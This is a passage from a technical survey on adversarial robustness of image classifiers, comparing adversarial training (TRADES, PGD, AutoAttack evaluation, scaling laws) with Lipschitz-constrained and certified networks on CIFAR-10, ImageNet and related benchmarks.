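Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked images, so one loss had to reward both correct and stable predictions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated the two aims. They split the robust error, the share of inputs that are misclassified under the worst allowed perturbation, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

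The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lies within ε of the decision boundary. If the inputs lie on a line and the label switches every ε, a perfect classifier has no natural error but a boundary error of 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so it is more robust than the perfect classifier.

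Both errors only count inputs, so they give no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replaced them with smooth losses and called the result TRADES:

loss = cross-entropy(F(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(F(x), F(x + δ)).

D measures how much the predicted class probabilities differ between the original and the perturbed image. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums p·log(p/q) over the classes for two sets of probabilities p and q. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 90% on the original image and 60% on the perturbed one. The first term of the loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With 1/λ = 6, the second term is 1.36, so training mainly reduces the difference between the two predictions, even though both are correct.

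PGD approximates the maximum, as in ordinary adversarial training. The search starts at a tiny random offset from x, because D and its gradient are both zero at x itself. The second term does not contain the label, so unlabelled images can also contribute to it.

Like a Lipschitz constraint, the second term of the TRADES loss promotes smoothness, but only within ε of the training images. Nothing limits the slope around a test image. Even near the training images, the term measures only the largest change in probabilities that PGD finds, not the change in scores. If the gap between two scores falls from 20 to 10, the probability of the correct class changes by less than 0.0001, so the term barely changes. TRADES networks can therefore be smooth around individual images, as Yang and colleagues measured, without having a useful Lipschitz bound.

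The weight 1/λ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness, much as the temperature and offset do for 1-Lipschitz networks. Zhang and colleagues varied it for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, using 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, or about 8/255:

| 1/λ | Unaltered | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

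A larger network with 1/λ = 6 reached 84.92% accuracy on unaltered images and 56.61% under the same attack, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered the larger network's accuracy under attack only to 56.43%.

### The cost of a training step

In ordinary training, each step consists of a forward pass and a backward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, because it computes gradients for both the activations and the weights. The whole step therefore takes about three times as much computation as the forward pass alone.

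A PGD step needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights, so its backward pass costs about 1 unit and the step costs 2. Training with k steps of PGD, followed by a normal update, therefore costs

(2k + 3) / 3

times as much as ordinary training. This gives 1.7 for one step, 5.7 for seven and 7.7 for ten. Simply counting passes would give k + 1, which is too high because the attack's backward passes are cheaper.

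TRADES takes a little more computation because it also processes the unaltered image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted 27 units of computation for a training step with ten PGD steps, nine times as many as for an ordinary training step. The attack takes 20 units, a reference pass on the unaltered image takes 1, and the final update on both versions of the image takes 6. After training, the network runs as fast as any other network of the same design.

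### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks can usually keep training long after they have fitted every training image without getting worse on new images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that adversarially trained networks do get worse, which they called robust overfitting. In their CIFAR-10 run, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% soon after they reduced the size of the weight updates, which they did after 100 passes through the data. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

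It occurred on all four datasets they tested and in both norms. The table gives percentage accuracy under PGD.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2 | 37.5 |
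| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 37.0 | 5.2 |

The best figures slightly overstate robustness because Rice and colleagues chose them using the test images, but this bias cannot explain drops of this size.

Plain PGD training, stopped at the right time, matched the 56.6% robust accuracy reported for TRADES at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The TRADES result also relied on an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment, the robust accuracy of TRADES fell from a peak of 55.9% to 49.4% by the end of training. Much of the apparent lead of TRADES over the network of Mądry and colleagues, almost ten points, may therefore have come from early stopping rather than from its loss.

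Neither changing the size of the network nor lowering the learning rate more gradually prevented robust overfitting. Penalties on the weights and the usual ways of altering training images, such as blanking out patches or blending two images, did no better than early stopping. Only adding unlabelled images did better, producing a more robust network at some points in training, although the results fluctuated widely.

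A plausible reason more data helps is that a network can lower its adversarial loss by memorising a safe region around each training image, and these regions overlap very little with those around new images. If most images appear only once or a few times, memorising them is less useful than learning features that stay reliable under attack. Hu and colleagues suspected the same kind of memorisation in LipNeXt, a certified network, when they trained it without generated images.

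### Broken defences and AutoAttack

Many other defences from this period looked strong only because they were tested against weak attacks. Zhang and colleagues list five CIFAR-10 defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018. Under attack, four kept between 0% and 9% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, and the fifth kept 15% at 0.015. All five relied on gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless to an attacker without moving the decision boundary away from the data.

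Very large scores alone can mask a gradient. For two classes, the gradient of cross-entropy is proportional to the probability of the wrong class. If the scores differ by 200, this probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit precision, and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing the scores by 100 raises the probability to 12% and restores the gradient without changing the classifier's predictions. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and rescaling the scores made PGD much more effective at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031.

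They also found that PGD depends heavily on its step size, which the authors of a defence had to choose for themselves. Their test, AutoAttack, removes such choices by running four fixed attacks:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set times (after 22, 41, 57 and 70 of 100 steps, then more often). If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.
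- Auto-PGD on a second loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give 2/4, and so do 500, 300 and 100, so enlarging the scores cannot hide the gradient. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
- Square Attack tries random changes to square patches and looks only at the resulting scores, so masked gradients do not affect it.

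AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein used it to retest more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, in several norms and at various radii. It gave lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and for 13 models the difference exceeded ten percentage points.

Adversarial training was one of the few defences that no one had broken. It has an advantage over defences that only disrupt the gradient because it already trains against a search with random starts and several steps. To keep the loss low, the network has to resist perturbations along the whole search, so flattening the loss at the original image is not enough. Its measured robustness has also held up fairly well under stronger attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues report that recent CIFAR-10 networks, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, are usually only about one percentage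 point more accurate under 40 steps of PGD than under AutoAttack.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, cites later work showing that TRADES can mask gradients at some batch sizes, learning rates and values of 1/λ. Another attack was more effective than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defended models, so AutoAttack also misses some adversarial examples. Talluri also describes a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack for each model was below random guessing. Robustness to one kind of perturbation is therefore little evidence of robustness to others.

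### Generated images and scaling laws

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) combined TRADES with images from a better diffusion model. Bartoldson and colleagues report the resulting accuracy as 70.69% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. This is 14 points above the original TRADES result, even though AutoAttack is stronger than the attack used in that earlier test. The images do not account for the whole gain, because the network was also much larger, with 267 million parameters, and the training averaged the weights over time.

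To find out how far this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 combinations of network and dataset and fitted a scaling law to the results:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of images seen in training. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. The fitted law predicted the results for two image generators that were not used in the fit.

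Under the law, the best use of more computation for high-quality images is to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in computation should make each roughly ten times larger. By this standard, the network of Wang and colleagues was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same amount, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

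Their best network reached 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. During training it processed 500 million images, counting repeats, drawn from the original training set and 300 million generated images. This took more than 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual additions and multiplications.

The law predicts that robust accuracy at this radius will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Reaching the study's estimate of human robust accuracy would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 processors. This is a very long extrapolation, because the largest runs used to fit the law took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs by the study's formula for computation, four billion times less. The figure is more useful as evidence that scaling the current method is impractical than as an estimate of how much computation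 robustness would require.

Bartoldson and colleagues then tested whether people could classify the attacked images that their best network got wrong, either because of the attack or from the start. Three members of the team classified all 2,629 of these images and got about 64% right, 25 percentage points less than on the unaltered versions. If people classified all the other images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because they no longer showed a clear object or appeared to show one of another class. Without these invalid images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%.

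This result complicates Yang et al.'s argument from the distances between classes, although three colleagues are a small sample and the attack targeted the network rather than them. A classifier may be able to keep the original label throughout the allowed region, but for some images that label no longer matches what people see.

### Current results and the cost in accuracy

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. For each dataset and radius, the table gives results for the most robust model, in per cent, then two measures of accuracy lost on unaltered images, in percentage points. The first compares the most robust model with the best ordinary classifier of any design. The second is the average loss across all robust models for which Bunzel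 found an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture.

| Dataset, norm and radius | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Loss against best ordinary | Average loss, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.28 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 21.0 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 12.2 | 8.5 |

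All four leading models use MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues introduced in 2024. It modifies a trained network so that small deviations of a feature from its average have no effect. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, which would put the ℓ∞ record at 73.71%. The newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may also lack more recent results.

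The leading ℓ2 model is 0.17 points more accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary network that Bunzel matched it with. That network is a smaller one from the same family, with a different depth and width, so the difference does not show that a network can gain robustness at that radius without losing accuracy. About half of the matches are approximate in this way, so the last column omits them. Some of the best ordinary classifiers were also trained on very large outside image datasets, so comparisons with them reflect more than the effect of adversarial training.

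The loss of accuracy on unaltered images has shrunk over time on ImageNet. The robust models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% on these images and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%, while the best accuracy among ordinary models rose only from 87.5% to 91.0%. Newer architectures contributed to the improvement, since the early robust models were mostly older residual networks and the best current one is a transformer.

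## Direct comparisons of the two approaches, 2025–2026

The best reported results for Lipschitz networks and adversarial training come from different tests, so they do not show how much the two approaches differ in robustness. Papers on Lipschitz networks usually report certified robust accuracy (CRA) at ℓ2 radii from 36/255 to 108/255, while papers on adversarial training usually report accuracy under attack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 or an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

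### Converting between radii

An ℓ∞ attack of size ε can change every colour value by ε at once. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the ℓ2 length of the change can reach √3,072 · ε, or about 55.4ε. For ε = 8/255, this is 1.74. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r therefore covers every ℓ∞ attack of size up to r/55.4. The table gives r/55.4 in units of 1/255.

| ℓ2 radius | As a decimal | ℓ∞ attacks covered, in levels |
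|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.141 | 0.65 |
| 72/255 | 0.282 | 1.30 |
| 108/255 | 0.424 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 4.60 |
| 1.74 | 1.740 | 8.00 |

Withstanding the usual ℓ∞ attacks, of up to 8 levels, does not imply withstanding the usual ℓ2 attacks, of length up to 0.5, or vice versa. A network that withstands every ℓ∞ attack of 8 levels is only sure to withstand ℓ2 attacks of length up to 8/255, or 0.031, because an ℓ2 attack can put its whole length into one colour value. At length 0.5, it can move that value by 127 levels.

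The conversion factor grows with image size. For a 224-by-224 colour photograph it is 388, so the usual ℓ∞ radius on ImageNet, 4/255, allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 6.1. That is 43 times the radius at which papers on Lipschitz networks usually report certified ImageNet results, 36/255.

Results at different radii in the same norm are still partly comparable, because true robust accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. A CRA at 0.5 is therefore also a lower bound on true robust accuracy at 36/255, and accuracy under attack at 36/255 is also an upper bound on it at 0.5.

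### Both kinds of ResNet-18 in one study

Chiron and colleagues trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with AutoAttack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. All the networks follow the layout of ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network. The Lipschitz version uses the orthogonal convolutions of Boissin and colleagues, MaxMin activations, and weighted averages in place of residual sums.

They trained networks at eight values of the Lipschitz bound L, from 1 to 128, instead of fixing it at 1. To set L, they multiplied each of the 18 layers by L^(1/18), which is 1.21 for L = 32. With cross-entropy loss, raising L has the same effect as lowering the temperature. A network with L = 32 is a 1-Lipschitz network trained at temperature 1/32, with its scores multiplied by 32.

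The paper's own method, Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST), sets L by calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it correctly classifies 80% of the images on which it is 80% confident. Confidence here is the highest class probability that softmax computes from the scores.

A 1-Lipschitz network tends to be underconfident because its class scores cannot differ enough. If the correct class leads each of the nine others by 1, the certified radius is 0.71, five times 36/255, but softmax gives the correct class a probability of only e/(e + 9), or 23%. An ordinary network, which can enlarge its scores freely, tends to be overconfident.

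The standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides the scores of a finished network by a number T. The user picks the T that minimises cross-entropy on held-out images. Dividing by T also divides L by T, so every certified radius stays the same and the network becomes no more robust. LiST uses the same T during training instead. After each pass through the data, it computes the best T on a tenth of the training images, which it has held out, and updates the constraint:

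L ← L / T.

If L is 40 and the best T is 1.25, the next pass uses L = 32, and the weights adapt to the tighter constraint. This phase of training ends when L has varied by less than 0.1% over 30 passes. The network then trains for 100 more passes with L fixed and the held-out images added back.

On CIFAR-10, four starting values of L between 0.01 and 10 all led to nearly the same final value, about 35. The method settled at 25 on CIFAR-100 and 15 on Tiny-ImageNet. Calibrating a finished 1-Lipschitz network would not have found these values, because a network trained under a looser constraint learns a different and more accurate function. The best multiplier for a finished 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 was about 1.85.

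Chiron and colleagues proved that a calibrated L exists if the best T changes continuously with L, because the best T is below 1 for small L and above 1 for large L. The continuity is an assumption about how training behaves, and they left open whether there is only one such L.

LiST can also include an offset ξ in the loss, as Prach and Lampert do. The offset increases the margins, which makes the network more confident on the held-out images, and the update then lowers L. The table gives averages over three runs, in per cent. The last column gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, followed by the direction of the error.

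| Network | Unaltered | AutoAttack, 0.5 | CRA, 36/255 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.0 | 0.3 | none | 4.7, over |
| PGD training | 87.0 | 61.9 | none | 7.7, over |
| L = 1 | 63.1 | 47.5 | 55.9 | 23.0, under |
| L = 4 | 78.2 | 51.8 | 62.1 | 13.5, under |
| L = 16 | 85.5 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 3.2, under |
| L = 32 | 86.7 | 41.9 | 30.8 | 1.6, over |
| L = 128 | 88.6 | 32.8 | 0.8 | 5.5, over |
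| LiST, ξ = 0 | 86.6 | 43.3 | 34.5 | 0.8 |
| LiST, ξ = 3 | 76.9 | 53.0 | 63.1 | 1.2 |

PGD training gave the highest accuracy under attack. The most robust LiST network scored 8.8 points lower than the PGD-trained network under attack and 10.1 points lower on unaltered images. LiST without an offset matched the PGD-trained network on unaltered images but scored 18.6 points lower under attack.

The Lipschitz constraint still provides robustness, since even the network with L = 128 kept 32.8% accuracy under attack, while an ordinarily trained network kept almost none. Newhouse and colleagues found a similar benefit in two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks that both had 45% accuracy on unaltered images. The network with the much smaller Lipschitz bound (15.2 versus 7,619, with vectors measured by the average size of their entries) kept more of its accuracy as the attacks grew stronger.

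### What the calibration results mean

The PGD network was more overconfident on unaltered images than the ordinary network. Chiron and colleagues cite earlier work that found adversarially trained networks less overconfident, so the result may depend on the training setup. They did not apply temperature scaling to any of the networks they compared with LiST. Temperature scaling takes little computation and does not change any prediction, so LiST's practical advantage is that it needs no correction afterwards.

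Without an offset, calibration severely limits the certificates. At LiST's final value of L = 34.66, a certified radius of 36/255 requires a margin of √2 · 34.66 · 0.141 = 6.9. Even if all nine other classes tie for second place, softmax converts this margin to a confidence of 99.1%. The network can therefore certify this radius only for images it classifies with at least that confidence, which should be rare for a calibrated network with a 13% error rate on the dataset. The offset avoids this problem by leading to a smaller L, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images by almost ten percentage points.

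The figures for ξ = 0 are also less stable than the others. In a separate test of training set sizes, Chiron and colleagues report a CRA of 25.8% for the same setting and L, nearly nine points below the figure in the main comparison, where the standard deviation over three runs was only 1.8 points.

Several differences in setup limit the comparison with PGD training:

- The PGD network used an ordinary ResNet-18 and trained for 200 passes through the data. The Lipschitz networks trained for about 2,200. Each PGD pass takes more computation, and with ten attack steps 200 of them would equal about 1,530 ordinary passes, but the paper gives neither the number of steps nor the training radius.
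- The PGD result is weak for this radius. Rice and colleagues' network had 68.9% accuracy at the end of training and 71.6% at its best, though under PGD instead of AutoAttack.
- The Lipschitz results are weak too, since other networks trained without generated images had already certified about 70% of test images at 36/255.

### Looseness and lost robustness

The gap between an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack (A) and a Lipschitz network's certified accuracy (C) has two parts. If B is the Lipschitz network's accuracy under the same attack, then

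A − C = (A − B) + (B − C).

The difference A − B measures how much less robust the Lipschitz network is to attack. B − C estimates the looseness of the certificate, based on images that survive the attack but have no certificate. It can be an overestimate, because some of those images may fall to an attack that nobody tried. All three figures have to refer to the same radius.

LiST reports A − B at radius 0.5 but no certified accuracy at that radius. Its results still give a lower bound on the looseness (B − C) at 36/255, because accuracy under an equally effective attack cannot be lower at the smaller radius. At 36/255, the L = 128 model has a B of at least 32.8% and a C of 0.8%, so the looseness is at least 32 points. For L = 32, it is at least 11 points.

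Several of the Lipschitz networks described earlier have both figures at the same radius on CIFAR-10. BCOP was attacked with PGD and the others with AutoAttack.

| Network | ℓ2 radius | Under attack | Certified | Looseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP, large | 36/255 | 64.1 | 58.3 | 5.8 |
| Cayley, large | 36/255 | 65.1 | 59.2 | 5.9 |
| SLL, X-Large | 36/255 | 70.3 | 64.6 | 5.7 |
| SLL, X-Large | 108/255 | 60.2 | 47.3 | 12.9 |
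| SLL, X-Large | 1 | 39.4 | 21.5 | 17.9 |

At radius 36/255, certified accuracy is about six points below accuracy under attack, whichever layer the network uses. For SLL networks, this gap doubles by 108/255 and triples by radius 1. The SLL rows are approximate because Araujo and colleagues attacked the networks before correcting the error in their program.

The PGD-trained network of Rice and colleagues had 71.6% accuracy under attack at radius 0.5, so it would have at least that at 108/255 (0.424). This is at least 24 points above SLL's certified accuracy at that radius. As a rough split, 12.9 points of the gap come from the looseness of SLL's certificate and at least 11.4 from SLL's lower robustness. The networks differ in more than the training method, and PGD is an easier test than AutoAttack, but a perfect certificate for SLL would apparently close only about half of the gap.

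De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, studied another kind of certified network, trained like those of Wong and colleagues to minimise a computed bound on the worst-case loss. They used AutoAttack to compare the best of four such training methods with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, at radii that included 36/255 in ℓ2, certified training gave accuracy up to 25 percentage points lower on unaltered images and up to 15 points lower under attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, the differences reached 35 and 20 points, at smaller radii. Certified training was more robust only on MNIST in the ℓ∞ norm.

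Lipschitz networks would probably lose less accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. At this radius, BCOP was already 11 points more accurate on unaltered images than Wong and colleagues' residual network, and later Lipschitz networks improved on BCOP by a wide margin.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that the gap grew, on both CIFAR-10 and artificial data, when they increased the radius or let the attacker choose from more directions at the same radius. On the artificial data, it also grew when they moved the classes closer together. They attribute all three effects to unstable neurons, which are ReLU units whose input can be either positive or negative within the allowed perturbations. The computed bound has to cover both cases, which makes it loose. This explanation does not apply to a global Lipschitz bound, which does not examine neurons in this way, although the SLL figures also show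 looseness growing with the radius.

De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) give a complete breakdown of results at one ℓ∞ radius in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*. They trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with PGD and with interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value under any allowed perturbation, layer by layer. It treats neurons as independent, so the bounds can be too wide. If two neurons both copy a pixel that lies between 0.9 and 1.1, their difference is always zero, but IBP bounds it between −0.2 and 0.2. Training on the worst-case loss computed from these bounds makes the intervals narrower.

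The table lists accuracy under AutoAttack and certified accuracy, both in per cent, followed by the two parts of the gap in percentage points. PGD training used ten attack steps.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | PGD, attacked | IBP, attacked | IBP, certified | Lost robustness | Looseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.1 | 29.4 | 29.0 | 10.7 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 21.6 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
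| CIFAR-10, 24/255 | 15.1 | 16.7 | 16.6 | −1.6 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 24/255 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

IBP bounds are very loose on an ordinary network but almost exact on one trained for them, so nearly the whole gap at 8/255 is lost robustness. A tight bound alone does not show that a certified network is good, because training can tighten the bound by giving up accuracy under attack. At the two larger radii on CIFAR-10, IBP training matched or beat PGD training without using any attacks, but both networks get about four in five images wrong at these radii.

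### How robust accuracy grows with training data

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* gives strong evidence against the idea that 1-Lipschitz networks lose robustness because they cannot fit the training images with wide margins. Prach and Lampert trained a fully connected network with AOL layers on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs, with an offset of √2 and without altering the images. The network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at radius 1, but it failed to generalize, doing much worse on test images at every radius. An earlier random-label experiment by Béthune and colleagues had left open whether fitting becomes a problem at larger radii.

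They then trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, using proportionally more passes for smaller subsets to keep the computation equal. Each doubling of the data added about five points of CRA at a radius of 36/255, the figure cited earlier. Over a wider range, the curve is S-shaped, starting nearly flat at chance level on CIFAR-100 and flattening again near 100% on MNIST. More computation on the same images helped much less than adding data. After long training, a fully connected network did about as well in CRA as a convolutional one, which is not the case for ordinary accuracy.

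Prach and Lampert suggest that the gain per doubling is steady because predictions may depend on the few training images closest to the test image. If so, the chance that the n-th image is among them is proportional to 1/n, and the total gain from n images grows as the logarithm of n. From the measured distances, they estimate that CIFAR-10 behaves like data with about 28 dimensions. It would then take some 10³¹ training images to have one at a distance of about 1 from a typical test image. This estimate applies to a nearest-neighbour classifier, and a network that learns more general features should need fewer.

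The same work identifies information that ordinary networks can use but robust classifiers have to do without. It splits CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them. Directions 513 to 3,072 contain only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network given only these directions classified 85% of test images correctly. A 1-Lipschitz network given the same directions certified only 9% of the training images. An ordinary network reached 39% accuracy from just the last 1,024 directions, which contain 0.02% of the variance. For a typical image, this part has a length of about 0.2, so an attack of that size could delete it entirely.

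The loss determines whether a network uses these directions. Using one architecture and one family of losses, Prach and Lampert obtained 93.2% accuracy on unaltered images with a CRA of zero at one setting, and 76.8% accuracy with a CRA of 61.7% at another.

They tested 1-Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing, not adversarial training. The argument about small directions should apply to adversarial training too, since any attack can overwrite those directions. More data also clearly helps adversarial training, as the earlier results with extra and generated images showed. But the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues describes loss rather than accuracy, and for a different norm, so it does not show whether doubling the data helps adversarial training as much as it helps a Lipschitz network.

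The gain can also disappear if the constraint changes with the data. In the LiST experiments without an offset, L rose from 15.7 with 10,000 training images to 34.7 with 50,000:

| Training images | L | Unaltered | AutoAttack, 0.5 | CRA, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 52.5 | 33.5 | 30.1 |
| 5,000 | 12.9 | 71.7 | 39.6 | 37.4 |
| 10,000 | 15.7 | 77.4 | 41.1 | 37.6 |
| 25,000 | 27.1 | 83.7 | 42.4 | 30.1 |
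| 50,000 | 34.7 | 86.9 | 41.5 | 25.8 |

Under Chiron and colleagues' calibration rule, adding images beyond 10,000 raised accuracy on unaltered images, but accuracy under attack stayed the same and CRA fell by 12 points.

### Combining the two approaches

Training Lipschitz-constrained networks on adversarial images has had mixed results since Parseval networks. Singla and Feizi found no benefit from using skew orthogonal convolutions in an adversarially trained network.

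De Palma and colleagues had more success with penalties from certified training, which they tuned for accuracy under AutoAttack instead of for certificates. They wanted to fix a weakness of single-step adversarial training, which is much faster than PGD training but can suffer from catastrophic overfitting, where the network suddenly loses all its accuracy against multi-step attacks while still resisting single-step ones. When they trained an 18-layer residual network with the fast gradient sign method, this happened about halfway through training at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and within three epochs at 24/255.

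One of their remedies, ForwAbs, penalises the widths of the intervals that reach the output. It starts with a width of 2ε for every colour value and multiplies by the absolute values of the weights at each layer:

w₁ = 2ε·|W₁|·1, w_k = |W_k|·w_(k−1).

The 1 is a vector of ones, and the penalty is the sum of the last layer's widths times a constant. For the ReLU network that computes |x|, the first layer has weights 1 and −1 and produces two widths of 2ε. The second layer adds these to get 4ε, although |x| can vary by at most 2ε. The widths do not depend on the image. Dividing the last layer's widths by 2ε bounds how fast each score can change in the ℓ∞ norm, so ForwAbs is in effect a soft Lipschitz penalty. Using it with attacked images resembles the combination in Parseval networks, but the test is much stronger.

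The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for the seven-layer network on CIFAR-10. The single-step method is N-FGSM, which adds strong random noise before the step.

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 37.8 | 7.1 | 0.2 |
| One step with ForwAbs | 37.9 | 17.6 | 14.4 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.3 | 18.2 | 11.5 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.1 | 21.1 | 15.1 |

The ForwAbs penalty prevented the collapse at the two larger radii and made almost no difference at 8/255, where no collapse occurred. It needs one extra forward pass per training step. IBP certified at most 0.5% of the test images for these networks, so the penalty improved robustness but did not produce usable certificates.

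Another remedy, Exp-IBP, combines the two losses as a weighted geometric mean:

loss = (loss under attack)^(1−α) · (IBP loss)^α.

Exp-IBP is equivalent to adversarial training at α = 0 and to pure certified training at α = 1. On CIFAR-10 at 24/255, it reached 14.8% robust accuracy when trained with a one-step attack and 16.5% with a five-step attack, compared with 15.1% for ten-step PGD training. Exp-IBP can also produce certificates, and at 16/255 nearly all the images it classified correctly under AutoAttack were certified.

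These gains did not extend to harder problems. On CIFAR-100, PGD training remained better than any combination. The intervals also widen with every layer, like the product bound on the Lipschitz constant. Before training, the 18-layer network's IBP loss was more than 10¹⁰ times that of the smaller networks. Tuning for the largest radius considerably lowered accuracy on unaltered images. All the networks were far less robust than the best adversarially trained ones, which reach about 75% robust accuracy at 8/255.

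Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, replaced the search for an attack with random noise. For each training image x, they draw a noisy copy x′ and penalise the network φ, which turns images into feature vectors, if it moves the two too far apart:

penalty = max( 0, ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² − L²·‖x − x′‖² ).

The penalty needs no inner optimisation, so training with it takes much less computation than adversarial training. On MNIST, the best network trained this way kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD at an attack size of 0.20, while networks without the penalty lost nearly all of their accuracy. The experiments did not include an adversarially trained network, and the paper calls the robustness empirical because sampling does not guarantee the Lipschitz bound.

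Random noise is also a poor way to find the direction that a network stretches most. Suppose a network on CIFAR-10 images stretches one direction tenfold and ignores the other 3,071. It stretches a typical random perturbation by a factor of only about 10/√3,072 = 0.18, so a penalty with L = 1 would almost never detect the problem. PGD would find this direction in one step because it follows the gradient, and a constraint on the spectral norm would prevent the tenfold stretch.

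## Input gradients and explanations under the two approaches

The gradient of a score with respect to the image shows an attacker which colour values to change, and it can also help to explain a prediction. A saliency map displays the size of each entry of the gradient, so its brightest pixels are those that affect the score most when they change slightly. Moving the image along the gradient until the predicted class changes gives a counterfactual image, which shows what would have to be different for the classifier to decide otherwise. Ideally, the counterfactual image differs from the original as little as possible.

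For ordinary networks, both kinds of explanation often look like noise. Following the gradient leads to a nearby point on the decision boundary, and if the network is easy to fool, that point may have little to do with what distinguishes the classes.

Saliency maps can also be unstable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes attacks that substantially change a ReLU network's saliency map while leaving its prediction almost unchanged. The network's score is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the boundaries between pieces. The proposed remedy is Lipschitz stability, which limits how fast the explanation can change with the input.

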